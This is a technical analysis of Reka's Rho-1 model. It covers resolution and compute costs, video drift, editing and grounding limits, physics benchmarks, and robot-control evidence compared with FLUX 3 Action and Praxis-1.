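A 672-by-384 frame has about 258,000 pixels, roughly an eighth as many as a 1920-by-1080 frame and a little over a quarter as many as a 1280-by-720 (720p) frame. An object spanning 2% of the picture's width is 13 pixels wide in a Rho-1 video and 38 in a 1920-by-1080 one, so a distant window or a small sign can easily blur.

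Raising the resolution increases computation faster than it increases the number of pixels, because of attention. Twice as many pixels means about twice as many tokens. Most of the network processes each token separately, so that part of the computation doubles. But attention compares every token with every other one, so that part quadruples.

Cosmos 3 uses 256 tokens for a 512-by-512 picture. At that rate, a Rho-1 frame would take 252 tokens and a 1920-by-1080 frame would take 2,025. Comparing all the tokens within a frame would take about 64,000 comparisons for the Rho-1 frame and 4.1 million for the larger one, or 65 times as many. The ratio is the same for a whole clip.

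The total time rises at a rate between these two, depending on how much of it goes to attention. If the distilled Rho-1 needs one second for a clip now, the same clip would take between 3.6 and 13 seconds at 720p, and between 8 and 65 seconds at 1920 by 1080. So at 720p, the model might no longer keep up with playback.

Longer clips also add tokens, and tests of MiniMax H3 show the effect. In LMSYS's test on eight H200 chips, a 5-second clip took 39.7 seconds and a 10-second clip took 112.4, or 2.8 times as long. The increase is much smaller if each token uses only some of the others. ComfyUI Wiki reports that a version of H3 that skips 90% of attention takes 16.2 seconds for a 5-second clip and 31.1 for a 10-second one, just under twice as long.

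Small frames also reduce the memory Rho-1 needs for its context. An ordinary video generator can discard a clip after delivering it, but Rho-1 has to keep the clip in its context to answer questions about it later. In a model with the dimensions of Cosmos 3, the keys and values for five seconds of 1920-by-1080 video would take up almost 9 gigabytes. Reka could enlarge the finished videos with a separate upscaling model, but that would add the kind of second model it wants to avoid.

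### Comparison with other video models

MiniMax H3 is the closest comparison, because several groups have published detailed timings for it. Its test resolution of 1344 by 768 is twice Rho-1's in each dimension, so each frame has four times as many pixels.

| Model | Denoising steps | Resolution | Hardware | Time for a clip of about 5 seconds | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1, base | 99 | 672 × 384 | Not stated | 4.2 or 6.7 seconds | Reka |
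| Rho-1, distilled | 8 | 672 × 384 | Not stated | About 1 second | Reka |
| MiniMax H3 | 49 | 1344 × 768 | 8 H200 | 39.7 seconds | LMSYS |
| FastH3 (distilled H3) | 4 | 1344 × 768 | 8 B300 | 4.4 to 4.6 seconds | vLLM |
| FastH3 with reduced attention | 4 | 1344 × 768 | 1 B200 | 16.2 seconds | ComfyUI Wiki |

Rho-1 looks more than four times as fast as FastH3 on eight B300 chips, but FastH3 generates four times as many pixels, plus sound. It also takes half as many denoising steps. A rough calculation can adjust for the differences in pixels and steps. Each FastH3 step took 0.70 seconds in vLLM's test. With a quarter of the tokens, a step would take a sixteenth to a quarter as long, so eight steps would take 0.35 to 1.4 seconds. Decoding and writing the file would add about 0.4 seconds if their time fell in proportion to the pixel count. FastH3 would then need 0.7 to 1.8 seconds for a clip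 like Rho-1's.

Reka's figure of one second is within this range. If Reka used eight chips of the latest generation, Rho-1's speed is good but roughly as expected at this resolution. If it used one or two, Rho-1 is considerably more efficient than FastH3. The calculation ignores any fixed delays and the difference in size between the networks. It also does not account for quality, and vLLM had not yet compared FastH3's output with the original H3's across many clips.

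Other developers have reduced the number of steps further. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI影片生成只需2步！pi-H3 1.5登場 RTX 3090約15秒就能生成5秒影片* (2026) covers pi-H3 1.5, which needs only two. According to its developers, it can make a 5-second clip in about 15 seconds on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. Video generation faster than playback also predates October. gen-ai.news' *[AINews] Fal’s H3 Max Live breaks the infinite videogen barrier* (2026) reported it at the end of August for a model from the company fal.

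Rho-1 makes video at a lower resolution than two other models released in 2026. gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) describes a model that makes 15-second clips at 720p and lets users revise them in conversation, much as in Reka's lighthouse session. gen-ai.news' *Visko launches Orbis, a new real-time AI video model* (2026) describes a model that accepts new prompts while it streams 4K video, which has about 32 times as many pixels per frame as Rho-1's.

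Reka's own earlier model also does better for customers who only need video. It streams 720p video at 24 frames per second, fast enough to keep up with playback, on a single server with H100 chips, usually eight of them. Each frame has about 3.6 times as many pixels as Rho-1's. The earlier model has 30 billion parameters and only makes video, whereas Rho-1 has 19 billion for all its tasks.

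## Whether Rho-1 keeps track of a scene

Reka says Rho-1 produces "an evolving world state". The term covers whatever the model carries forward about a scene from one turn to the next. Reka labels the KV cache "State" but does not define the term further. It could mean at least three things, some much harder to achieve than others.

Rho-1 has a world state in the simplest sense, because its KV cache holds a record of earlier tokens. A user could test this by asking which of two videos came first, or by asking for the sunny version of a scene again after a snowstorm version.

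World state could also mean a consistent picture of the scene, in which all the images and clips show the same lighthouse, with the same number of stripes and the same house beside it. A good test is to ask for the view from the opposite side, where a house that stood to the right of the tower should appear to the left. Having the earlier picture in context does not guarantee this, because the network still has to infer what the scene looks like from the new position.

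The most demanding meaning is a simulation that stays correct for things out of view. Suppose a boat sails out of the frame on the left, and the camera turns away and comes back ten seconds later. The same boat should appear, farther along its course. The model therefore has to remember the boat and work out how far it has moved. A painted mark on a wall would test only memory, because it doesn't move.

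Reka promises "a persistent, interactive simulation" to users who steer Rho-1 with real-time controls, which implies keeping track of a scene in the most demanding sense. A robot would need this too. If its arm passes in front of a cup and the model loses track of the cup, the robot may knock it over.

### The lighthouse conversation, turn by turn

Reka's recorded session is the most detailed public example of Rho-1 working on one scene. A co-founder of Reka described its recordings as unedited, but the published replay cuts off the longer passages of reasoning, so that description can apply only to the results. Reka also chose which session to publish, so even if the results are unedited, they could be the best of many attempts.

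The user asks Rho-1 to draw a striped lighthouse by the sea from a "low aerial view", and the model writes a shot plan and makes the picture. This shows that Rho-1 can turn a description into an image, but there is no earlier scene to keep track of yet. The plan slightly changes the request, to a "low-angle aerial view". In photography, a low-angle shot looks up from below, while a low aerial view looks out from a small height.

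The user then asks for a box around the lighthouse, and Rho-1 draws one. The model can evidently interpret a picture it has made and match a word to part of it. But this is an easy case, because the lighthouse is the one large, striking object in a still image. The model did not have to choose between two similar towers or follow an object through a video.

**Animate.** The next step is a video of a slow drone flight towards the lighthouse. According to its written reasoning, Rho-1 starts the clip from the existing picture, which helps keep the lighthouse recognizable. The clip tests some sense of depth, because nearby rocks should grow faster than distant ones. It doesn't test memory, because the lighthouse should stay in view and any rocks that leave the frame never return. An ordinary video generator could make the same clip from the picture and a one-line prompt.

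**Edit.** The user asks for a heavy snowstorm, with the lighthouse, the house and the camera movement kept exactly the same. This turn provides the best evidence in the session. The user's first request did not mention a house, so the model probably added it. In its reasoning, Rho-1 calls the house a small white building beside the lighthouse, though the user had not given its size or colour. Rho-1 may have taken these details from the picture or the clip, but they could also be in the first shot plan, which the replay cuts short. To repeat the camera movement, the model must have used the first clip or its plan.

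Even so, the model could produce a good result here without a simulation, by repainting the old clip frame by frame without representing what is behind the tower. The user's prompt is also unusually careful, as it specifies white snow "in natural colors" and lists what must not change. Perhaps someone at Reka had tried simpler prompts and got tinted snow or a different house, which would fit the brittle editing that Reka acknowledges.

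Finally, the user asks what changed between the two videos. Before answering, Rho-1 writes that the first video was "clear, sunny, with falling snow", which is wrong because snow fell only in the second. Its answer leaves out this mistake and describes a clear, sunny day with a blue ocean, then a snowy version with a muted, overcast tone.

Attention may have mixed details of the second clip into the description of the first, since both are in the context, or the slip may just be a badly formed sentence. The model may have answered correctly because it went back to the right clip, or because language models tend to avoid phrases as unlikely as a sunny day with falling snow. One example is not enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

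The answer would be weak evidence even without the slip. The user had asked for a snowstorm with snow settling on the rocks and grass, so a model that could read only the text could have given nearly the same reply. A question about something nobody had written down, such as the number of windows visible at the end of each clip, would be a better test. The answer also leaves out whether anything changed that should have stayed the same.

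The session thus gives good evidence of a record and some evidence of a consistent picture. It does not test the simulation, because the lighthouse never leaves the frame and returns.

### Why long videos drift

Reka acknowledges that long videos from Rho-1 gradually lose their structure, probably because the model builds each new stretch of video on its own earlier output. If the first clip ends with a slightly crooked gallery around the top of the tower, the model starts the second clip from that frame and treats the crooked gallery as part of the scene. The second clip adds errors of its own, and the third starts with both. Training can make this worse if the model is trained only to continue real footage, because it never has to recover from frames with such mistakes.

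A simple model shows why the outcome depends so much on whether errors shrink or grow between clips. Let $e_n$ be the error at the end of clip $n$, $\delta$ the new error that each clip adds, and $a$ the share of the old error that survives:

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + \delta$$

A minute of video consists of about eleven clips of 5.3 seconds. Suppose each clip adds one unit of error ($\delta = 1$). If $a$ is 0.8, the total levels off at five units. If $a$ is 1, it reaches 11 units after a minute. If $a$ is 1.2, so that the network exaggerates old mistakes, it reaches 32 units and grows faster with each clip. The errors in a real scene can't be added up as a single number like this, but the calculation helps explain why a model that makes excellent short clips can still fail at long ones. Better clips reduce $\delta$, but the error still keeps growing unless $a$ is below 1.

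Developers have tried several ways to achieve this. Self-Forcing, which Krea used in 2025, trains the model to continue its own videos, not only real ones, so that it trains on imperfect frames. Helios's developers simulate drift during training for the same purpose and report videos of about a minute.

Another approach is to give the model more information about the original scene. *ConsID-Gen* (2026) supplements the starting picture with pictures of the same object from other angles. A single photograph of the lighthouse does not show the back of the tower, so a generator has to invent it and may do so differently each time. A picture of the back gives it a reference. This could suit Rho-1, whose context can hold several pictures at once, but it helps only when such pictures exist. For an imaginary lighthouse, the model would first have to generate them and keep them consistent.

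Image-quality scores can miss drift, because a sharp picture of the wrong lighthouse can still score well. *ConsID-Gen* therefore includes a benchmark that measures changes in an object's shape and appearance across viewpoints and over time. It focuses on rigid objects, for which any change of shape is a mistake. The same test doesn't work for waves, which naturally change shape.

Reka could run a similar test by asking Rho-1 for a five-minute video from a drone that circles the lighthouse once a minute. In still weather, the view at the end of each lap should match the first frame, so most differences in the tower, the house and the rocks would be errors. Reka could repeat the test with a hundred scenes and report how long it takes for half of the videos to contain a visible structural mistake. It does not appear to have published such a figure.

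### How long interactive worlds stay consistent

Google DeepMind's Genie models are a useful comparison because users can move around in the worlds they generate. Users often look away from things and back again, so mistakes in the model's memory quickly become obvious.

In 2024, some of these worlds did not persist when the player looked away. The programmer Simon Willison tried one model that lost track of the player's location and generated a new world whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground. According to Willison (2024), Genie 2 at least partly solved this, since it could correctly redraw parts of the world that had gone out of view.

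Genie 3 followed in August 2025. heise online's *Genie 3* describes a Google video in which a character paints on a wall, turns around and then looks back, and the paint is still in the same place. Reka's lighthouse session does not include this kind of test. However, the paint does not have to move or change while it is out of view, and Google chose the example itself.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* explains that Genie 3 generates one frame at a time, taking into account up to a minute of earlier detail. DeepMind said its worlds stay consistent for "multiple minutes". WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation* reports that Google gave a lower estimate in a later talk at the Game Developers Conference, saying that the worlds begin to lose consistency after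 about one minute because of limited memory. Earlier prototypes stayed consistent for a few seconds.

Both figures could be right. If the model can use only the last minute of a scene, it may not reproduce a room that the player left two minutes ago, while the room the player is standing in stays stable for much longer. The shorter figure is the better guide when things leave the view and return.

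The current version, Genie 4, appeared in October 2026 and adds sound and talking characters. gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models run in the background and help keep the simulation consistent. Longer sessions still contain visible errors. gen-ai.news' *Genie 4 is now available* (2026) reports that Google released it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November, but had not yet described all the technical improvements over Genie 3. It is therefore unclear how far Genie 4 has extended the one-minute limit.

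Reka has not given a comparable time for Rho-1, and the recorded session contains only two short clips of the same scene. In principle, Rho-1 could keep a minute or more of video in its context. If it had the same dimensions as Cosmos 3, a minute of video at 512 by 512 pixels would fill about 13 gigabytes of KV cache. But the network would still have to find the right frame and use it correctly. On public evidence, Genie 3 is well ahead at keeping a scene consistent while a user explores it. Even one of the best-funded laboratories in the field still has trouble with long sessions in Genie 4, which uses a second model to help.

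### Why an edit can depend on its wording

Another limit that Reka acknowledges is brittle editing. An instruction may work in one wording and fail in another that means the same thing.

Rho-1 seems to edit a video by generating a whole new clip, whereas ordinary photo software changes some pixels and leaves the rest alone. In the recorded session, its output included the plan to "generate video:1 from the same scene as video:0". The model then has to reproduce everything that should stay the same, from the position of the house to the speed of the drone. If the old clip influences the result too much, the snow will barely be visible, but if the instruction does, the lighthouse may change too. The right balance varies from edit to edit, and the wording of the request can easily upset it.

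Rho-1's shot plan probably adds to the problem. "Make it winter" does not mention the camera or the house, so the plan has to fill in those details. If it describes only a snowy coast, the model may not preserve the house. Training examples probably matter too. Pairs of real videos that differ in a single respect are very rare, so developers often create them artificially, with instructions that may cover only a small part of the ways people phrase requests.

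The Decoder's *Video AI models hit a reasoning ceiling* describes an attempt to make video models more precise by training one, VBVR-Wan2.2, on examples of visual reasoning. When the task was to remove an object from a scene, VBVR-Wan2.2 left everything else alone, while OpenAI's Sora 2 also rearranged other things. In a rotation task, Sora 2 confused the object it was supposed to turn with the target area. The right training data can therefore help, but VBVR-Wan2.2 still produced flicker and duplicate objects in longer sequences, and the researchers doubt that more data alone will solve the remaining problems.

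Another remedy is to limit the edit to one region. If the user wants a red door, the model could locate the door in every frame, and the software could copy all the other pixels from the original. This protects the background completely, but it works only if the model finds the door every time. It also doesn't help if the user wants to add a snowstorm, which changes almost the entire picture.

To measure brittleness, a tester could write ten versions of the same instruction and run each one ten times with different starting noise. Suppose half of the 100 edits succeed. If every wording works about five times out of ten, the model is unreliable regardless of wording, and the user can retry the same prompt. If five wordings always work and the other five never do, the wording is the problem, and retrying a failed prompt won't help.

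The tester should also score the requested change separately from everything that was supposed to stay the same. With a single combined score, a clip that keeps the right lighthouse but adds no snow could score as well as one that adds convincing snow but shows a different lighthouse.

### Following an object through a video

Grounding means tying a word or phrase to the right object and place. Reka acknowledges that Rho-1 does this unreliably across video. The model drew the box in the lighthouse session on a still picture, so the box doesn't show how well Rho-1 handles the harder problem of grounding in video.

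Reka's other models show how different the two tasks are. Reka Edge, which has 7 billion parameters, does well on still pictures. Reka's *Beyond Recognition* gives it a score of about 93 on RefCOCO-A, a test of finding what a description refers to in a picture, compared with about 81 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

In video, a model also has to keep track of which object is which. If two gulls fly behind the lighthouse and come out on the other side, a model can put a box around each gull in every frame where it is visible and still confuse the two. If the gulls look alike, it can tell them apart only by combining their positions, speeds and directions from before they disappeared.

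Reka tested this on broadcasts of motorcycle races with twenty riders, where teammates rode almost identical motorcycles. General models that take images and text could not tell teammates apart, even with a full list of the riders. Reka instead built a system that compares how the motorcycles look, collects evidence from several clips and reads numbers where they are visible. It also uses the rule that two riders in the same frame cannot be the same person. This system named 90.9% of competitors correctly, compared with 39.6% for the baseline.

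The improvement is impressive but uncertain. Reka's confidence interval runs from 76.4% to 96.9%, which is consistent with 30 correct answers in 33 cases. All the footage came from one weekend, and Reka attributes part of the gain to cleaning up the evaluation. The system is also a pipeline of several components, so the result reflects the ability of a specialized method rather than that of Rho-1.

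Keeping a written map of the scene is another possible remedy. *Denser Input, Worse Agent* examines how models' beliefs about the position of objects change over several turns. These beliefs drifted at similar rates in models that received text and in models that received images, so poor visual perception is only part of the problem. The researchers then added separate components that recorded the scene in an external map. The maps became more accurate with all three models, but the effect on the final answers ranged from helpful to harmful, depending on the model, because a model must also reason properly with the map to benefit from it.

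*Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering* offers a good way to measure scene tracking. It uses artificial first-person sequences and varies one difficulty at a time: the number of objects, the number of duplicates, the length of the path or the change of viewpoint. Leading models got much worse as the difficulty increased, while people's scores stayed nearly perfect. The same method could show whether Rho-1 has more trouble with identical objects, long absences or unusual camera angles.

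A tester would also need a score for the boxes. The usual one divides the area that the predicted box shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1. A box three pixels too far to the right scores 0.94 for an object 100 pixels square but only about 0.6 for one 13 pixels square, so Rho-1's low resolution puts it at a disadvantage with small objects. The score doesn't depend on which gull is in the box, so the tester should also count how often a box jumps from one gull to the other.

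### How well models notice impossible events

In April 2026, Reka published PhysicalRealismBench, which tests the related ability to notice when something in a video breaks the laws of physics. Its first version has 550 synthetic videos. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 score of only 39.5% (Reka, 2026).

According to Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench*, the company built the test by simulating scenes with correct physics and using a program to insert one error into a copy of each. An object might vanish, hover, change shape, pass through a wall or start moving without a push. This gave 250 pairs of videos that differ only in the error. To test whether models report an error where there is none, the other 50 videos show an object that passes behind something and comes out normally.

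The F1 score combines missed errors and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of errors the model finds, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of errors it misses. A model that finds 100 of 250 errors and raises 150 false alarms would score 40%. Reka counts an error as found only if the model also names the right object and the right part of the video, so the low scores partly reflect strict marking. For example, a model that notices a ball vanishing but points to the wrong frames gets no credit.

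Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench-U* describes a later version of the benchmark, in which the best score rose to 60.1% and the lowest was about 14%. GPT-5.5 got the best score, with the frames supplied as individual images. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that models improved, because the new version has 1,300 videos and six kinds of error instead of five, and Reka's earlier post already listed GPT-5.5 among the models it had tested.

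In one experiment on the causes of the mistakes, Reka printed a random number on each of 120 frames and asked models to read them all. When the frames were shown as a video, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 72% of the numbers and Qwen3.5-plus reported none. Both read every number when they received the frames as separate images. When the numbers went up in order, Gemini got all of them from the video too, which suggests that it guessed the numbers on frames it hadn't seen. A model that skips frames can easily miss the moment when a ball disappears.

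When an object near the edge of the picture vanished, models also often answered that it had left the scene, even if it had been standing still or moving too slowly to get out. The models did much better when Reka gave them the object's position in every frame as text. On videos of objects that start moving without a cause, this raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 141%. So the models seem to have learned a fair amount of physics but have trouble extracting positions from pixels.

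These results make Rho-1's trouble with grounding less surprising, but they do not measure Rho-1. Reka does not appear to have published a Rho-1 score on either version. Newer models have come out since the tests.

The benchmark measures only how well a model judges videos, and a model that does this well could still generate impossible events. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used human experts to study generated videos. According to Reka's summary, people could find a physical error in the vast majority of them, while the best automatic judge found only a fraction. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026) tested older generators such as Sora and Runway and found no relation between how realistic the videos looked and how well they followed physical laws.

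Automatic judges are therefore a poor way to check Rho-1's simulations at present, but Reka's synthetic scenes offer an alternative. A tester could give Rho-1 the start of a video in which an object is about to pass behind a screen, let the model generate the rest and compare the result with the simulator's version. The simulator determines exactly where and when the object should reappear, so the tester would only have to measure Rho-1's error.

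## How Rho-1 outputs robot actions

Unlike its text, images and video, Rho-1's robot actions change what the model receives next. A user can ask for another picture if a generated one shows a cup in the wrong place, but a robot arm that reaches for the wrong place may knock the cup over, and the next camera frame will show the spill.

### The control loop

A robot and its model work in a loop. Suppose the instruction is "put the cup on the shelf":

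1. One or more cameras take pictures of the scene, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position. The software passes all this to the model along with the instruction.
2. The model predicts the next second or two. A world action model produces a short video of the hand closing around the cup, together with the movements of the joints and gripper.
3. A controller converts those movements into motor commands, and the arm moves.
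4. The cameras take new pictures. The software discards whatever is left of the old prediction and starts again from step 2.

The loop corrects many mistakes. If the cup slides two centimetres when the fingers touch it, the next picture shows its new position, and the model can adjust. The loop also limits drift, because real frames keep replacing the predicted ones.

How often the loop repeats affects how quickly the robot can react. A robot that carries out a two-second prediction in full cannot respond if someone moves the cup in the meantime, and a hand moving at 30 centimetres per second travels 60 centimetres in that time. Most systems can instead carry out only the first part of a prediction and then make a new one, but this takes more computing for every second of movement.

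### Three ways to put a model in charge of a robot

A vision-language-action model predicts only the movements, while a world action model also predicts what the cameras will record. In symbols:

$$\text{vision-language-action:}\;\; p(a \mid o, \ell) \qquad\quad \text{world action:}\;\; p(a, v \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $o$ stands for the current observation (including the arm's position), $\ell$ for the instruction, $a$ for the next movements, and $v$ for the video of the same period. The first kind usually needs less computation, since a few dozen movements take up far fewer tokens than a video.

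In *Flex-π*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a 6-billion-parameter world action model that can predict the full future or, to save time, only the actions. They report that it did two to six times as well as the strongest alternatives on difficult tasks with two real robot arms.

The third option is a planner that only writes text. Given an image of the scene, it might write "move the plate, then pick up the cup", and a separate policy or program would turn each step into movements. General language models have become surprisingly good at directing robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. The fifth attempt was remarkably good. Painting suits this approach because the paper stays still while the model plans its next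 move.

Rho-1's two heads would allow all three. In June, Reka announced planning by simulation, which would go further than an ordinary world action model. But Reka does not seem to have explained whether Rho-1 generates any future frames while it controls an arm.

### What LIBERO measures

LIBERO, released in 2023, is a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Researchers built it to study how a robot carries over knowledge from one task to the next, but it has become a standard test for robot policies in general. Most developers report results on four suites of ten tasks each:

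- **LIBERO-Spatial** uses the same objects in different arrangements. The arm might have to pick up the bowl beside the plate instead of the one on the cabinet.
- **LIBERO-Object** changes the object that the arm has to put in a basket.
- **LIBERO-Goal** keeps the scene the same and changes the goal, for example from opening a drawer to turning on the stove.
- **LIBERO-Long** has tasks with several steps, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door.

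The other 90 tasks are shorter ones, which developers often use for training.

The simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so it can score each attempt automatically. An attempt to put a bowl on a plate, for example, succeeds if the bowl is on the plate before time runs out. Attempts get no partial credit and usually no penalty for side effects, so one can still count as a success if the arm knocks over a bottle on the way. Developers typically run each task 50 times and report the percentage of successes.

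Leading models had passed 95% on average by 2025, which leaves little room to tell them apart. But *LeRobot v0.6.0 Adds World Models, Reward Models, and an Open GR00T* reports about 88% for a preliminary version of GR00T, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, for the LeRobot software.

These scores are high partly because the test closely resembles the training. LIBERO comes with 50 human demonstrations of each task, and developers usually train on them before testing. The objects start in only slightly different positions in the test, so a policy can do well by repeating a memorized movement with small corrections.

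LIBERO-Pro, a later version of the LIBERO test, changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored over 90% on the original test scored zero under some of these changes. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the testers had replaced the target with a different object.

LIBERO-Plus varies seven factors, including the camera angle, the lighting and the starting position of the arm. Modest changes reduced success rates from about 95% to below 30%, and changes to the camera and the arm's starting position had the largest effect. Changing the wording of the instructions had little effect because the models largely ignored them. In several of the original suites, the arrangement of the objects is enough to identify the task, so a policy can succeed without using the instructions.

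Developers have since improved their results on the harder versions. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) reports the highest success rates among the methods compared on LIBERO-Pro and another variant, LIBERO-OOD, but the model first had extra training for each benchmark. Training a policy for a benchmark's changes makes the benchmark a weaker test of how the policy would handle changes it wasn't prepared for.

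### What Reka shows of Rho-1

Reka's announcement shows no physical robot. Its robot examples appear to be runs in LIBERO, and Reka does not appear to have published a success rate for Rho-1 on LIBERO or any other robot test.

Example runs can establish that a model produces movements in a form the simulated arm accepts, and that it can sometimes finish a task. This is a real achievement for a network that also converses and makes videos. But like the lighthouse session, which Reka selected, they don't show how often it succeeds. A policy that succeeds only one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts:

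$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Even if Reka had not selected the runs, a handful would be too few to show that the policy is reliable. A policy that succeeds 40% of the time would complete three runs in a row about once in 16 tries.

Good policies nearly always succeed on the original LIBERO, so a successful run there does not distinguish an excellent policy from one that has memorized the tasks. Moving the camera, swapping two objects or asking for the other bowl in the same scene would help tell them apart. Asking for the other bowl would be particularly useful for Rho-1, because its supposed advantage is that language, vision and actions share one context. If Rho-1 ignored the instruction as other policies did, the shared context would not have made its actions follow language any better.

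### FLUX 3 Action

Black Forest Labs published far more evidence for FLUX 3 Action. The company first trained the network mainly on video, then on video and actions together, and finally adapted it to a particular robot. It released the weights, the code and a report on the training.

The company's main test is RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark of 120 tasks in realistic simulated scenes. It is much harder than LIBERO. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, averages about 97% on LIBERO after training on its tasks but succeeds in 28.0% of attempts on RoboLab-120. GR00T N1.6 succeeds in 7.2%. FLUX 3 Action reached 42.9%, the highest score on the leaderboard at the time, according to Black Forest Labs. OASIS WAM, a closed system, came second with 39.0%.

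Black Forest Labs also made faster versions by distillation. One no longer needs the extra guidance pass, and the other needs only a single denoising step. The company timed them on NVIDIA's B200 chip:

| Model | Success on RoboLab-120 | Processing time per second of robot movement |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action, without the guidance pass | 42.2% | 0.048 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action, single step | 37.9% | 0.015 seconds |
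| Cosmos 3 Nano | 36.8% | 0.150 seconds |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 0.032 seconds |

The single-step version needs less than half as much computation as π0.5, even though it also predicts video. This is impressive because the usual objection to world action models is the amount of computation they need. Cosmos 3 Nano, the earlier open world action model, needs almost five times as much as π0.5.

Black Forest Labs points out, however, that the advantage over π0.5 doesn't mean each prediction arrives sooner. FLUX 3 Action predicts 2.13 seconds of movement at a time, while π0.5 predicts one second. Multiplying these durations by the figures in the table gives about 0.03 seconds per prediction for both the single-step version and π0.5. If a robot makes a new prediction every half-second to react quickly, both models therefore need about the same amount of processing. FLUX 3 Action saves computing only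 if the robot carries out more of each prediction before making the next one.

Using a single step lowers the success rate from 42.2% to 37.9%. The faster single-step version may still be the better choice for a robot that sorts parcels and can try again. Both versions fail more than half the time on this benchmark, and all of these results come from simulation.

### Praxis-1

Runway, known for its video generators, announced Praxis-1 in September 2026 and released the weights on 11 November. The model has 27 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token because it is a mixture of experts. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports success rates on RoboLab-120 of 46.2% for Praxis-1 and 42.9% for FLUX 3 Action.

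Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action is small enough that chance could explain it. Runway's figure comes from 1,200 attempts. If the figure for FLUX 3 Action comes from the same number, Praxis-1 succeeded about 39 more times, a difference of 3.3 percentage points with a margin of error of roughly four points. The true margin may be somewhat smaller, because this calculation ignores that both models attempted the same tasks. Praxis-1's lead over Cosmos 3 Nano and π0.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

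Runway also tested Praxis-1 on SimplerEnv, which simulates existing robots. After Runway adapted the model to a Google robot absent from its training data, the model succeeded in 80.0% of attempts. RT-1, the policy Google originally made for this robot, reached 52.4%, though it is several years old. The results are good evidence that Praxis-1 can transfer to a new robot.

Unlike Reka, Runway has shown its model on physical robots. Three partners have run it on their own machines: Noble Machines on a legged humanoid, Standard Bots on an industrial arm and Ultra on a two-armed warehouse robot. Runway's release announcement names these robots but gives no success rates for them.

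*Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that at Noble Machines, Praxis-1 learned to handle planks from thirty minutes of examples and cleared a disordered pile six times out of ten. If this refers to ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Thirty minutes is very little training for a new task on a humanoid, but a warehouse would need a much higher success rate.

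In an earlier experiment, adding much more video helped only modestly. According to *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, Runway increased the video in the initial training from 10 hours to 1,000, and the average distance between the target and where the robot placed an object fell from about 18 centimetres to 16.

Ordinary web video worked about as well as video from remotely operated robots. With 1,000 hours of web video, the error was 16.1 centimetres, and with the same amount of robot video it was 16.0, a difference within the margin of error. Since web video is far cheaper, this also supports the idea behind Reka's household recordings. But Runway still adapted the model with robot data afterwards, so web video replaced only part of the robot data.

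### How Rho-1 compares

| | Rho-1 | FLUX 3 Action | Praxis-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 19 billion | 7 billion | 27 billion |
| Main purpose | Conversation, images, video and actions | Robot control | Robot control |
| Public weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| RoboLab-120 | No published score | 42.9% | 46.2% |
| Published evidence of robot control | Example runs in simulation | Benchmark scores in simulation | Benchmark scores in simulation and trials by partners on physical robots |

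Rho-1 has much less published evidence of its performance as a robot policy than the other two, and there is currently no figure for comparing it with them. It could still turn out to be a good policy, since it is similar in size and nothing in its design rules this out.

A model's size affects where it can run. Runway says Praxis-1 works on Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer small enough to fit inside a robot. Reka has not said whether Rho-1 can do the same. If it runs only in a data centre, every prediction has to travel over a network, and a lost connection would leave the robot without new instructions. O'Shei notes that open weights let a manufacturer adapt a model without handing its robots' data to another company.

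A user could ask Rho-1 why it picked up a particular cup, or request a picture of how the table should look afterwards, without adding another model. The other systems are not designed for this. Rho-1's explanations might not match the actual causes of its movements, because a network can produce a plausible explanation that had no influence on the action.

### Does simulating consequences make a robot safer?

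When Reka merged with Moonvalley in June 2026, Malinowski said that simulation would let robots "reason about consequences before they act" and so make AI much safer. The idea is reasonable, since a person who imagines a glass falling can move it before reaching across the table. A vision-language-action model has no explicit step for imagining consequences. For this to work in a robot, the predictions must include rare harms, the robot must have time to check them, and some rule must stop a dangerous movement.

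**Predicting the harm.** A world action model does not automatically check its own actions. It generates the movements and the video together, usually after training on demonstrations in which the task goes well. The video therefore tends to show the intended result. A check needs the answer to a different question: if the arm makes this particular movement, what will happen? In symbols, the model needs to estimate

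$$p(v \mid o, a)$$

where $a$ is now given and may be a bad movement. To learn this, the model needs examples of movements that go wrong. Serious accidents are rare in recordings of household work, and companies cannot ethically stage the worst ones, so many examples would have to come from simulation.

Current predictions are not accurate enough to rely on. Chen found that existing world action models often predict the wrong motion in unfamiliar settings, which leads to wrong actions. *1x world model*, a paper from the robot maker 1X, notes that the predictions of learned models degrade quickly as they reach further into the future. But a robot may need to predict several seconds ahead to detect that a badly placed pan will fall.

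Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between robot policies' results in the company's world model and their results on real robots. This suggests that simulation is a promising way to compare policies before anyone puts them on a robot, which could improve safety. But a model that predicts average success rates well can still miss a rare movement that injures someone.

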